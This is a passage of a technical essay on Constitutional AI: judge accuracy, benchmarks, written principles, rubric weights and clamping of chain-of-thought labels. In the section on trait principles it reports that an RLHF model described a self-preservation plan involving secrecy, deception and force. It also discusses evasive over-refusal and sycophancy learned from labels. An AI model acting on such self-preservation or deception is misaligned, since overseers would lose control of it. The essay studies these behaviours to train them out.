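Accuracy rose with model size. Letting the judge write out its reasoning first (chain of thought) improved accuracy significantly for larger models. Bai and colleagues got a further small gain by sampling five pieces of reasoning for each pair and averaging the probabilities, which also made them less extreme, since a single piece of reasoning usually commits the judge to one option. They predicted from the trend that models larger than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback.

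The prediction implies that the best judge still trailed the preference model at 52 billion parameters. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" plots the accuracies on a graph but doesn't state them in the text, so readers can only estimate the gap. The prediction also considers only how the judge improves with size. Larger preference models improve too, so a fair test would compare a larger judge with a preference model of the same size.

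### Identifying harm in whole conversations

Bai and colleagues ran two side tests on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming study. These used no preference model and no training for the task.

The first test used 254 conversations that both the crowdworker who held the conversation and an independent reviewer had rated at either extreme of a five-point harmfulness scale. Half the conversations were harmful and half were not, so guessing would score 50 percent. The language model had to decide whether the *assistant* had behaved harmfully or ethically. The human in these conversations was usually behaving badly, which may have confused small models and models that got no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). Models did noticeably worse with zero-shot prompting than with few-shot prompting or chain of thought.

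In the second test, models classified red-team conversations by type of harm. Bai and colleagues built 287 multiple-choice questions from the nine tags that crowdworkers had applied most often to these conversations, so guessing would score 11 percent. They took the results of both tests as a sign that AI should become more practical for identifying harm as models improve.

These tests are easier than labeling comparisons in one respect, because Bai and colleagues kept only the conversations at the extremes of the scale and so removed the cases on which people hesitate. Many of the pairs that the SL-CAI model writes are probably ambiguous in the same way. A model that reliably tells an assistant that helps plan a robbery from one that declines can still be bad at ranking two refusals.

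The nine-way test measures whether a feedback model can name the type of harm. A model that can do this could help a developer find out which kinds of harm it labels badly, which a single accuracy figure for all comparisons would not show.

### A weak yardstick

Even if a larger model matched the preference model on all 438 pairs, it could still be better or worse than a typical crowdworker at judging them. A preference model learns from many workers' labels, so it can average out careless mistakes, but it also has to reduce their judgments to one number per response, which can make it less accurate. Bai and colleagues could have settled the question easily by reporting how crowdworkers themselves scored on the pairs, but they didn't.

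Another problem is that the answers counted as correct are the judgments of Anthropic's researchers, with whom crowdworkers had agreed only about 63 percent of the time. A preference model that perfectly predicted the crowdworkers' preferences would be marked wrong wherever they differed from the researchers'. A high score on the HHH comparisons therefore shows agreement with a small team at one company, which isn't the same as matching human judgment in general. That may still be a reasonable target for a company that wants its assistant to follow its own principles.

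The preference model was also at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues suspected that training on human labels had led it to reward evasion, yet they wrote new test pairs in which the evasive response is wrong. Any preference model trained on those labels should fail some of these pairs, which makes its total score easier for a language model to match. The combined accuracy doesn't show how much this mattered, but separate results for the evasion pairs would have.

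The sample is also small. With 438 pairs, an observed accuracy between 80 and 90 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. At 80 percent accuracy, the margin is about 5 points on the 217 harder pairs and about 11 on a category of 50 pairs. Comparing two judges on the same test depends on the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 60 such pairs, one judge has to get at least 38 of them right for its lead to be clearly distinguishable from chance, which is a lead of almost 4 points overall. Judges described as "competitive" could easily differ by that much.

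Most of these limitations don't undermine the upward trend with model size. All the models judged the same pairs and were scored against the same answers, so a quirk in the researchers' taste can't easily explain why larger models do better. The trend is good evidence that AI labels would improve with better models, but weak evidence about when they would become as good as human labels.

### Agreement with human labels

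Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labelers' choices with crowdworkers' choices on thousands of pairs instead of hundreds. Their measure, AI labeler alignment, is the fraction of pairs in which the labeler gives the higher probability to the response that the human preferred. They round the labeler's two probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, to 1 and 0, so a hesitant correct choice counts as much as a confident one, and the result contains no information about calibration.

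The study used between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The dialogue pairs came from Anthropic's human comparisons. The labelers were Google PaLM 2 models that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning.

Agreement with people rose sharply with labeler size. On summaries, the extra-small labeler agreed with people on 62.7 percent of pairs, the small one on 73.8 percent and the large one on 78.0 percent. The order of the two options also affected the extra-small model's choices much more. Earlier researchers estimated that human annotators of this dataset agree with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time, so the large labeler looks about as good as another annotator. This comparison slightly overstates its accuracy, because Lee and colleagues kept only summaries on which the human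 expressed a strong preference, and those pairs are probably easier. They also varied labeler size only on summaries, so their results don't show that harmlessness judgments improve with size at the same rate.

On harmless dialogue, the large labeler's agreement stayed between 69.2 and 72.1 percent across the prompts in the table, which used short or detailed instructions, with or without written reasoning.

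| Prompt | No worked examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 69.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Short instructions, with reasoning | 70.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Detailed instructions | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.2 |

With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so most of the differences are too small to interpret. Worked examples seem to help when the labeler answers immediately. Reasoning helps slightly when the instructions are short and there are no examples, but otherwise it has no effect or lowers agreement. Bai and colleagues had found that reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of large models on the HHH comparisons. The results may differ because the HHH pairs contain subtle problems that a careful reader can find, whereas crowdworkers chose quickly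 and often for reasons that analysis could not recover.

The two teams also got different results from averaging several pieces of reasoning. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' labeler reached 78.0 percent agreement with one piece of reasoning, written by always taking the most probable next token. When they instead sampled 16 pieces with some randomness and averaged the probabilities, agreement fell to 76.2 percent at the lowest level of randomness and 72.8 percent at the highest. Four samples did about as well as 16. Lee and colleagues suspected that sampled reasoning is worse. That would explain the difference if Bai and colleagues' single piece of reasoning was also a random sample, because averaging five random samples should beat using one, even if a single non-random piece would beat both.

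### Is 72 percent good?

An agreement of 72 percent sounds poor beside the 90 percent and more on the original HHH pairs, but crowdworkers' labels contain mistakes, and a perfect judge would disagree with every one. If a share e of the human labels is wrong at random and the judge is right with probability a, then

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge that agrees with people on 72 percent of pairs is right 94 percent of the time if a quarter of the people's labels are wrong, but only 78 percent of the time if a tenth are wrong. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the maximum accuracy on test sets like Anthropic's at 60 to 70 percent because annotators disagree so much. The Google labeler slightly exceeded that, so the limit can't be exact, but it may not be possible to score much higher.

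The formula assumes that the mistakes are random, which is doubtful for harmlessness because the human labels favored refusals. A labeler that preferred a thoughtful explanation to "I can't answer that" would have lower agreement, even though Bai and colleagues would have wanted that choice. Higher agreement on this dataset can therefore mean a closer match to the preference for evasive answers that Constitutional AI was meant to remove.

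Lee and colleagues also trained reward models and measured how often these agreed with held-out human choices. Together with the labeler's best results, this gives the comparison between a prompted judge and a trained one that Bai and colleagues could only draw as a curve:

| Task | Prompted large labeler, best prompt | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
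| Summaries | 78.0 | 79.3 | 74.2 |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1 | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 72.1 | 69.7 |

The prompted labeler is as accurate as the human-trained reward model on harmlessness but seven points less accurate on helpfulness. This pattern happens to suit Constitutional AI, which uses AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Labels that favor evasive responses may again partly explain the pattern, since "pick the refusal" is an easy rule for the reward model to learn and for the prompted labeler to guess.

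The columns come from different samples of pairs, and the reward models were much smaller than the labeler, since all started from the extra-small PaLM 2. So a large model that wasn't trained for the task did about as well as a small one that was. As Lee and colleagues point out, the reward models trained on human labels also have an advantage, because their training and test labels came from the same source.

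In the last column, a reward model trained on AI labels scored lower than the labeler on all three tasks. Some of the labeler's judgment seems to be lost when a smaller model learns to imitate it, though the size of the loss is uncertain because the samples differed.

### Current judges and reward models

The HHH comparisons are now rarely used as a main test. Models already score close to the maximum, and newer models may have been trained on the answers, since Askell and colleagues released the original pairs and Bai and colleagues released the harder ones. Lambert and colleagues included the 221 original pairs in RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, but put them in a group of "prior sets" that counts half as much as the other groups. They gave this group less weight partly because its data is noisy and lacks clearly defined tasks. Their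 main results average the HHH pairs with three much larger human-preference sets, and the best models reach about 75 percent on that average.

The rest of RewardBench is 2,985 pairs in which people had verified that one response was better, usually for a reason that a reader can check, such as a bug in a program. Its safety section has 740 pairs and covers both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In 250 of them, the prompt only sounds dangerous, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. The correct choice in these pairs is the response that helps, so a reward model that had learned to prefer refusals would get them wrong.

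In 2024, specialized training made a large difference on this section. ArmoRM, the best open reward model, scored 92.2 percent with 8 billion parameters, while Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 chat model scored 69.2 percent with 70 billion.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Except for a small group with several right answers, each of its 1,865 prompts comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The prompted judges are general assistants.

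| Model | Type | Overall | Safety | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | trained reward model | 84.1 | 96.7 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 79.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted judge | 77.7 | 90.9 | 85.2 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | trained reward model | 76.5 | 96.4 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 76.5 | 89.5 | 74.9 |
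| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted judge | 75.4 | 90.3 | 75.0 |

The 2022 forecast has held up reasonably well. General assistants now rank alongside trained reward models near the top of the list. INF-ORM, a reward model, has the same total score as Claude Opus 4, but is seven points ahead on safety and five behind on math. The trained models in the table make errors on 3 or 4 percent of safety prompts, while the prompted judges make errors on 9 to 12 percent. With 450 safety prompts, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

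An error rate of 10 percent is still low for a choice among four responses. If the three comparisons between the right response and a wrong one were independent, a judge that gets 90 percent of prompts right would choose the right response over each wrong one about 96.5 percent of the time. The comparisons surely aren't independent, so the true pairwise figure is probably somewhat lower, but prompted judges have clearly become good at whatever this test measures.

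It measures safety fairly narrowly. According to Malik and colleagues, each safety item has one response that does not comply with the request and three that do, so a judge that always preferred refusals would do very well. Human labels can teach that preference, which makes the reward models' lead hard to interpret. The test also cannot show whether a judge prefers a thoughtful refusal to a curt one, which the harder HHH pairs were meant to measure.

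Malik and colleagues explain that the rankings used to train reward models may come from people, automatic checks or language models. A trained reward model that beats a prompted judge may therefore have learned partly from other prompted judges' rankings, so the table does not compare human labels with AI labels.

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write an evaluation and then give a verdict. They distinguish between choosing the right criterion and applying it rigorously. The criterion for a math problem is obvious and the difficulty is in applying it, but on a question of tone or helpfulness, a judge can reason flawlessly from the wrong criterion and reach the wrong verdict. To teach the models to choose the right criterion, they used short explanations that human annotators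 had written for their preferences.

The explanations helped most on subjective categories, but safety scores on RewardBench 2 were lower with them. The paper's 30-billion-parameter judge scored 88.4 percent on safety, while the same model trained only on whether its verdicts were correct scored 92.4. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted without further training, scored 94.0, and DeepSeek-R1, another general model, scored 86.0. The eight-point gap between those two is wider than the gap between many trained and prompted judges, so no single accuracy figure describes prompted language models. Safety scores on RM-Bench were closer together, at 95.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 94.8 for the paper's judge and 92.3 for DeepSeek-R1.

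Such figures are hard to compare across papers because the methods differ. Hong and colleagues left out the questions with several right answers, so their overall averages don't match Malik and colleagues'. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also leaves them out, uses another 500 cases to develop written guidance for its judges, and averages results over the remaining 1,263. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each general model and kept the better result.

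The published scores also don't cover the newest models. Hong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write evaluation criteria and Claude Sonnet 5 to grade creative writing, but the prompted judges in their benchmark results are models from 2025. Current assistants probably judge better than any of the figures here indicate, but how much better is unclear, particularly on safety, where there is little room for improvement above 95 percent.

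A developer who picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score could still end up with a poor assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used for training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their harder version of the benchmark predict well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several finished answers. The scores predict reinforcement learning results less reliably, because performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the assistant come from different model families. Constitutional AI partly avoids this problem because one model can judge the comparisons and another can supply the reward. The most accurate judge available could label the pairs, and a preference model from the assistant's own family could learn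 from its labels.

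## The written principles that guide the labels

In Constitutional AI, a written principle sets the question the feedback model answers, so its labels can be accurate only relative to that principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for labeling comparisons, separate from the 16 that guide critiques and revisions in the supervised stage. They said they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a larger group of stakeholders should eventually redevelop them and adapt them to each model's use and location. They also noted that the principles are worth studying closely because they are so few and contain very little information.

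### What the 16 principles ask for

Most of the principles combine several requests, so this grouping by main request is approximate.

| Main request | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm in general | 3 | Two ask for the most helpful, honest and harmless response, and one for the less harmful and more acceptable behavior |
| Avoiding named harms | 5 | Lists of things to check for, including racism, sexism, toxicity, violence, encouragement of illegal activity, and content unsuitable for children |
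| The conduct of a wise person | 2 | What a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, or someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi |
| Good manners | 3 | A friendly, respectful, cordial or pleasant response |
| No preaching | 3 | A harmless or ethical response that isn't preachy, accusatory or condescending |

The resulting "harmlessness" labels measure much more than harm. Three principles include helpfulness, and two of those also include honesty. Seven concern politeness or tone. Four don't mention harm, and with principles drawn at random, about 45,700 labels would have been based on those four.

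Under one of the four principles, the only criterion is which response answers in the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner. If one response cordially explained how to pick a neighbor's lock and the other curtly declined, the principle, read literally, would favor the explanation. This probably does little harm in practice, because the SL-CAI model rarely writes responses like that explanation.

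None of the 16 principles mentions evasion, although eliminating evasive responses was one of the paper's main aims. The closest are the requests for helpful or thoughtful answers. Much of the reduction in evasiveness probably came from other sources, such as the SL-CAI model's tendency to explain its objections and the human helpfulness labels. A reader who had only the list could not have predicted that the trained assistant would rarely be evasive, although this is one of its most noticeable traits. This is weak evidence against the hope that publishing a constitution would make the aims of training transparent.

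### One random principle per comparison

Different principles can favor different responses in the same pair. Suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Response A declines and tells the user to be ashamed of asking. Response B declines kindly, suggests a food bank, and adds that some people take unsold food from shops' bins, even where the law forbids it. A principle that emphasizes whether a response encourages illegal activity favors A, while one that calls for moral awareness without condescension favors B. The feedback model could give A a probability of 0.8 under the first principle and 0.3 under the second without either label being a mistake.

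Each pair gets only one principle, so the label would be either 0.8 or 0.3. The principles combine only later, inside the preference model, which doesn't receive the principle used for each label and so can't learn a separate score for each principle.

The loss for a soft label is linear in the label p. Averaged over the random draw, it therefore has the same gradient as the loss for the average label:

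expected gradient = sigmoid(s) − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16

Here s is the score gap and each p is the feedback model's probability under one principle. If 12 principles gave A 0.8 and the other four gave it 0.3, the average would be 0.675, and the best score gap would be 0.73. A label from a single randomly drawn principle trains the preference model toward a gap of 1.39 or −0.85, both far from 0.73. These errors cancel only because the dataset contains many similar pairs with different draws. Over 100 such pairs, the average label would typically fall within about two percentage points of 0.675.

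Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* that averaging over every principle for each comparison might give better data, but they did not test this because of the computation required. With 16 principles, it would take 16 times as many labels. It would remove the noise from drawing one principle at random without changing the average label, so a developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more by labeling additional pairs once each.

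Equal sampling also sets the priorities among the principles, though nobody chose them directly. An instruction to avoid illegal activity has the same weight as an instruction to be cordial. Two principles ask for helpful, honest and harmless responses in nearly identical words, so that request gets double weight. To give more weight to avoiding preachiness, a developer would have to write more principles against it or sample the existing ones more often.

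Bai and colleagues reported that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model "notably more robust" than using one principle for every label. This is probably because any single wording has quirks, which the assistant can learn to exploit if every label shares them. Using 16 wordings partly cancels these quirks, but not the errors that the feedback model makes under every wording. The finding was qualitative, and the only related measurement comes from the supervised stage, where using more principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were. The researchers expected more principles to make those answers more diverse but did not measure diversity.

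The researchers' other qualitative finding concerned the wording of the principles. When training for too long produced preachy assistants, they rewrote some principles to discourage overreactive and accusatory responses, and behavior seemed to improve. They had hoped written principles would allow this kind of quick correction, but they discovered what the list lacked only after training an assistant on it.

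### Testing specific principles against general ones

The 16 principles mix broad and narrow requests, so their success doesn't show which kind works better. Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to separate the two, focusing on subtler problems than abusive language. When someone asked Anthropic's helpful RLHF model what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, it produced a plan involving secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The team worried that models which produce such statements might one day oversee other models or choose real actions by reasoning in words, though they did not claim that the model wanted anything.

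The researchers chose five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on self-identity. For each trait, they wrote four principles and used a language model to generate just under 20,000 questions. One of the principles about power is the question of which response indicates "less of a desire for power and control".

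Even four principles can conflict. One principle on identity favors "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favors responses that don't imply that an AI system has a persistent identity across time. The answer "I'm the same AI I was a minute ago" should be preferred under the first principle but rejected under the second. A third favors consistency with the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who doubted that personal identity matters as much as people think, so the label depends on how well the feedback model can apply his views.

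The researchers followed the 2022 recipe for labeling, choosing one of the trait's four principles at random for each pair. A helpful RLHF model with 6.4 billion parameters wrote the responses. The researchers had stopped its training early because a less trained model gives more varied answers. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained one *trait preference model* on all five sets.

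Researchers tested the trait preference models on nine sets of questions about closely related traits, such as not wanting to be shut down. Most sets had 1,000 questions, each with one harmless and one risky answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. The largest trait preference model did clearly better than preference models trained on human labels for helpfulness alone or for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also did reasonably well on traits outside the original five, including narcissism and psychopathy.

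The sizes of the preference model and the model that wrote the responses both mattered. Preference models did not improve steadily with size from 6.4 to 52 billion parameters, but performance jumped between 52 and 175 billion. Response pairs from a 6.4-billion-parameter model trained a better preference model than pairs from models with 22 or 175 billion. Kundu and colleagues suspected that a small model's two answers differ more in meaning, while a large model's differ mainly in phrasing, which could lead the feedback model to judge style. Sampling the large model's answers with more randomness hardly helped. They called this explanation tentative, but it suggests that good principles are of limited use when the two responses barely differ in what the principles describe.

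For the general approach, the team wrote nine principles that all amount to doing what is best for humanity. Under one of them, the better response is the one that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The team used these principles to train two *good-for-humanity preference models*. They trained the first on the same questions and responses as the trait preference model, but with new labels, so any difference between it and the trait model must come from the principles. They trained the second on 97,706 new questions about a wider range of traits.

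On the nine trait tests, the good-for-humanity models did almost as well as the trait model. They did worst on self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it is hard to see how an AI's identity relates to the good of humanity. The general principles worked well on these traits only at 175 billion parameters.

The general principles did better on ordinary harm. The team tested the models on 500 pairs where four crowdworkers all agreed which response was more harmful, and on the 438 HHH comparisons. Both good-for-humanity models beat the trait model on both tests. The one trained on the wider range of questions also beat the human-trained helpful-and-harmless preference model on the 500 harm pairs, although none of its training data targeted ordinary harm.

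Three of the general constitution's nine principles contrast the good of humanity with an AI system's own interests or desires, which is very close to what the trait tests measure. The scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can infer from "do what's best for humanity" alone that an AI shouldn't seek power. The result on ordinary harm is more convincing because none of the principles mentions insults or crime.

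The researchers then trained three assistants with reinforcement learning, all from the same starting model. The first used only good-for-humanity labels, the second added an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons, and the third used a preference model like the one in the 2022 paper. Crowdworkers found the second assistant as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless. The first matched the third on harmlessness after 250 training steps, but then became evasive and less harmless than the third.

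Both good-for-humanity assistants expressed much less desire for power and self-preservation than the 2022-style assistant on 65 questions chosen because the helpful RLHF model kept answering them badly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles. The good-for-humanity labels came from questions about AI traits, while the 2022-style assistant's harmlessness labels came from red-team prompts, so it had less chance to learn about those traits. The trait preference model also scored the answers. On a separate set of multiple-choice tests, the good-for-humanity assistants were significantly less inclined toward power, survival, wealth and coordination with other AIs. But they answered "No" to nearly every question in a broader set about beliefs and personality, and Kundu and colleagues concluded that questions in that format weren't very useful for assessing them.

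### Who decides what a vague principle means

Kundu and colleagues concluded that both general and specific principles are useful. The argument for general principles is that nobody can list every harm in advance, and that each new trait would otherwise need its own questions and instructions. Specific principles give a developer finer control. They are also easier to check, because a reader can look at a pair and tell whether the label followed an instruction about illegal activity, but can hardly tell whether it followed one about the good of humanity. In the experiment, the specific principles did slightly better on the traits they described, and the general ones did better on harms that neither set described.

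Kundu and colleagues thought their general approach had a "potentially huge problem", because it leaves the interpretation to the AI system. That interpretation depends in some complicated way on the pretraining data and will vary with culture, language and era. They couldn't say whether the approach would reduce or perpetuate discrimination. They also warned that a model trained this way might appear robustly harmless but still fail unpredictably, and questioned whether removing *statements* about power makes a system safer, especially once models can distinguish their stated objectives from hidden ones.

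A developer who writes "do what's best for humanity" still makes a choice about values by choosing the feedback model, and that choice isn't visible in the constitution. More specific principles reduce this problem but don't remove it, because terms like "harmful", "unethical" and "socially acceptable" also need interpretation. Researchers have since developed a constitution with input from a broader public, but even if the public wrote every sentence, the labels would still depend on how a language model applies each sentence to a particular pair of responses.

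Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges, who must also apply general language to cases that its writers did not foresee, a problem lawyers have long argued about. He cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that regulating the future is hard because people don't know enough facts and haven't fully settled their aims. Both reasons apply to someone writing a labeling principle. In Caputo's simplified picture of judging, a judge starts from the rules, looks at how earlier courts applied them, and turns to justice or policy when several readings fit equally well. She then publishes her reasons, which help guide later decisions.

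In the basic version of Constitutional AI, the feedback model gives no reasons and labels each pair without reference to its other labels. It might apply "less harmful" differently to two similar pairs about robbery. The worked examples in its prompt serve as a few precedents, and adding examples might improve consistency more than lengthening the principles. Caputo discusses Constitutional AI alongside case-based reasoning, which builds alignment on past decisions.

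### Recovering principles from preferences

Recent research offers a way to measure how much the interpreter matters. *Inverse* Constitutional AI starts with a set of preferences, usually human ones, and has a language model propose a short list of principles to explain them. Researchers then test how well the list predicts choices they had held back. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a list isn't yet a decision rule, because it doesn't settle what to do when principles conflict or don't apply.

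Clifford and colleagues tested this with six language models on three datasets of preferences about chatbot answers. A model either picked a response using the whole list of principles, or judged the pair separately under each principle, with the majority deciding. The two procedures agreed on only 73.4 percent of pairs. The model with the whole list predicted 64.5 percent of the original choices, compared with 60.7 percent for the majority vote. They think part of this advantage comes from the model filling gaps in the list with its own preferences.

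They then discarded weak principles and rewrote borderline ones using examples of their failures. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78.4 percent, and the gap in accuracy shrank to about one point. Better wording therefore leaves less to the model's interpretation, though still a lot.

Constitutional AI avoids part of this problem because it applies only one principle to each comparison and does the averaging later. But some individual principles have the same problem. Under one, the feedback model must choose the response that is as harmless, helpful, polite, respectful and thoughtful as possible, with no guidance for when the most helpful response isn't the most harmless.

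Clifford and colleagues also measured how often different models apply the same principle differently, a problem that Constitutional AI doesn't avoid. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2 percent of the time. A single model agreed with itself on a repeated run 80.5 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore ordinary inconsistency, but about eight percentage points seem to come from models interpreting the same words differently. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0 percent. These principles came from general chat preferences, so the figures may differ for principles about harm. Still, a developer who upgrades the feedback model and keeps the same constitution can expect some labels to switch to the other response.

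Clifford and colleagues recommend looking for pairs whose labels change with the model or the procedure, and treating them as signs that the instructions are incomplete. This would suit Constitutional AI well, because labeling a few thousand pairs under each of the 16 principles would show whether a label near 50 percent comes from principles that conflict or from a feedback model that can't tell the responses apart under any of them. Resolving a conflict requires deciding which principles take priority, but if the model can't tell the responses apart, a better feedback model is needed.

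### Turning a constitution into weighted rubric items

Anthropic's constitution has grown far beyond 16 sentences. In 2023, Anthropic published a version for Claude that drew on documents such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version covers helpfulness, honesty, human oversight, avoiding harm and how Claude should balance its instructions. Anthropic said at its release that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings closely resemble the 2022 labels, but the model that makes them has far more text to interpret.

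In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) point out that even detailed principles leave a lot of freedom in how to reward particular behaviors and balance them against one another. Working outside Anthropic, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to convert the 2026 constitution into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and guidance for the grader. They wanted each item to cover a single behavior, with a higher score always meaning more of it, so overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items.

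Some behaviors can't be identified from a single response. For example, agreement with a user may be flattery or an honest opinion. To score sycophancy, the grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, to see whether the substance changes.

The reward for a response is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + … + w₈₉ · score₈₉

Only 89 items appear because many of the 329 rarely mattered in the experiments. To set the starting weights, the researchers had a language model rank responses according to the constitution and fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters, each of which scored and ranked the responses for its own training.

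The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, Google's open model, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Alibaba's Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. An ordinary preference model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned to reward flattery without anyone noticing, but here the positive weight made the mistake visible. When the researchers penalized sycophancy instead, the trained models' ratings of a piece of writing depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

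Explicit weights also require developers to decide how much each principle should count, a choice that is hidden when principles are sampled equally. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful and also more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues say their method doesn't determine where the balance should lie, but lets a developer see the balance and change it.

The models were fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set for each prompt. This gives a model little opportunity to exploit errors in the scoring. The rubric also gives no direct control over behaviors it omits. A preference model trained on whole-response labels might still capture such a behavior if the feedback model detected it.

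## Chain-of-thought labels and the 40 to 60 percent clamp

In the basic version of labeling, the feedback model picks a letter and gives no reasons. Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which it compares the two responses in writing before it picks. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, had improved accuracy on the HHH comparisons, and they wanted people to be able to inspect the decisions made during training. But after reasoning, the feedback model was almost certain of nearly every choice, and assistants trained on those probabilities gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, lowering any above 60 percent to 60 and raising any below 40 percent to 40.

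### Reasoning before the verdict

For this version, Bai and colleagues replaced the pretrained feedback model with the helpful RLHF model, which usually writes better reasoning. That model was trained with human labels for helpfulness only, so the method still used no human harmlessness labels.

The helpful RLHF model takes a conversation as input, so "Constitutional AI" rewrites the multiple-choice question as one. The human's turn contains the dialogue to be judged, a principle and the two responses. The assistant's turn opens with "Let's think step-by-step", a phrase from earlier research that prompts a model to reason, and the model continues from there.

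Six worked examples with handwritten reasoning come before the real question. In one, a user asks for an outline of an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire, with each section numbered. Response A has an introduction, a list of causes and a conclusion, but doesn't number the sections. Response B has five numbered points. According to the reasoning, the two outlines are "roughly comparable in quality" and neither is harmful or dishonest, but B is the better choice because it follows the formatting instruction.

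A careful labeler might put this pair at 60 or 65 percent for B. But the example ends with a plain choice of B, and a model that imitates it will end the same way. All six examples end with a choice, including one in which both responses explain how to drug someone and both are described as bad in the reasoning.

Each example gets a randomly drawn principle, but its reasoning stays the same whichever principle is drawn. The essay example can therefore pair a principle about racism and sexism with an argument about numbering. This shows the feedback model that it can reach a verdict without using the principle. Bai and colleagues don't report whether it learned to do so, but the risk matters because the method's values are supposed to come from the principles.

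### Why the probabilities become extreme

A language model's probability for the next token depends on all the text before it. Once that text includes "option (B) is the best response", there is hardly any doubt about the letter. A soft label should instead reflect how likely the model was to choose A before it wrote anything, which is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(r) · P(A | r)

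Here r is one possible piece of reasoning, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model would argue for A in 70 of 100 attempts, P(A) is about 0.7. A single attempt gives only P(A | r), which is close to 1 if that attempt argued for A and close to 0 if it argued for B. This extreme probability predicts the next letter well but contains almost no information about whether the argument was right.

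*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect by comparing the same judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning narrowed the distribution of verdicts in every setting with reported figures. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.065 to 0.002. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. In a two-way choice, these changes correspond to the favorite's probability rising from 99.6 to 99.9996 percent for GPT-4o and from 89 to 95 percent for Llama. Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening, in which the judge follows one line of argument and loses its initial uncertainty.

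GPT-4o was already highly confident without reasoning, so reasoning can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which argues for rewards whose numbers match real frequencies, describes judges as "badly overconfident" in general when their verdicts are read from next-token probabilities. Bai and colleagues attributed their extreme labels to the reasoning, but they had also switched from a pretrained model to one trained with reinforcement learning, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that such training damages calibration. They could have separated the two causes by having the helpful RLHF model answer without reasoning.

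### What the clamp does to training

Bai and colleagues report that without a clamp, the assistants learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to between 20 and 80 percent improved results slightly, and clamping to between 40 and 60 percent improved them further, so they used that range for their main results. They published no numbers for this choice, so readers can't tell how large either improvement was, and they don't mention trying a narrower range.

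For a probability p, the clamped label is

label = min(0.6, max(0.4, p))

The effect on training follows from the soft-label loss, which is lowest for a given label when the score gap is log(label / (1 − label)). When the gap is 0, the gradient's size is label − 0.5 for any label above one half.

| Label | Score gap with the lowest loss | Size of gradient at a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 0.05 |
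| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 |
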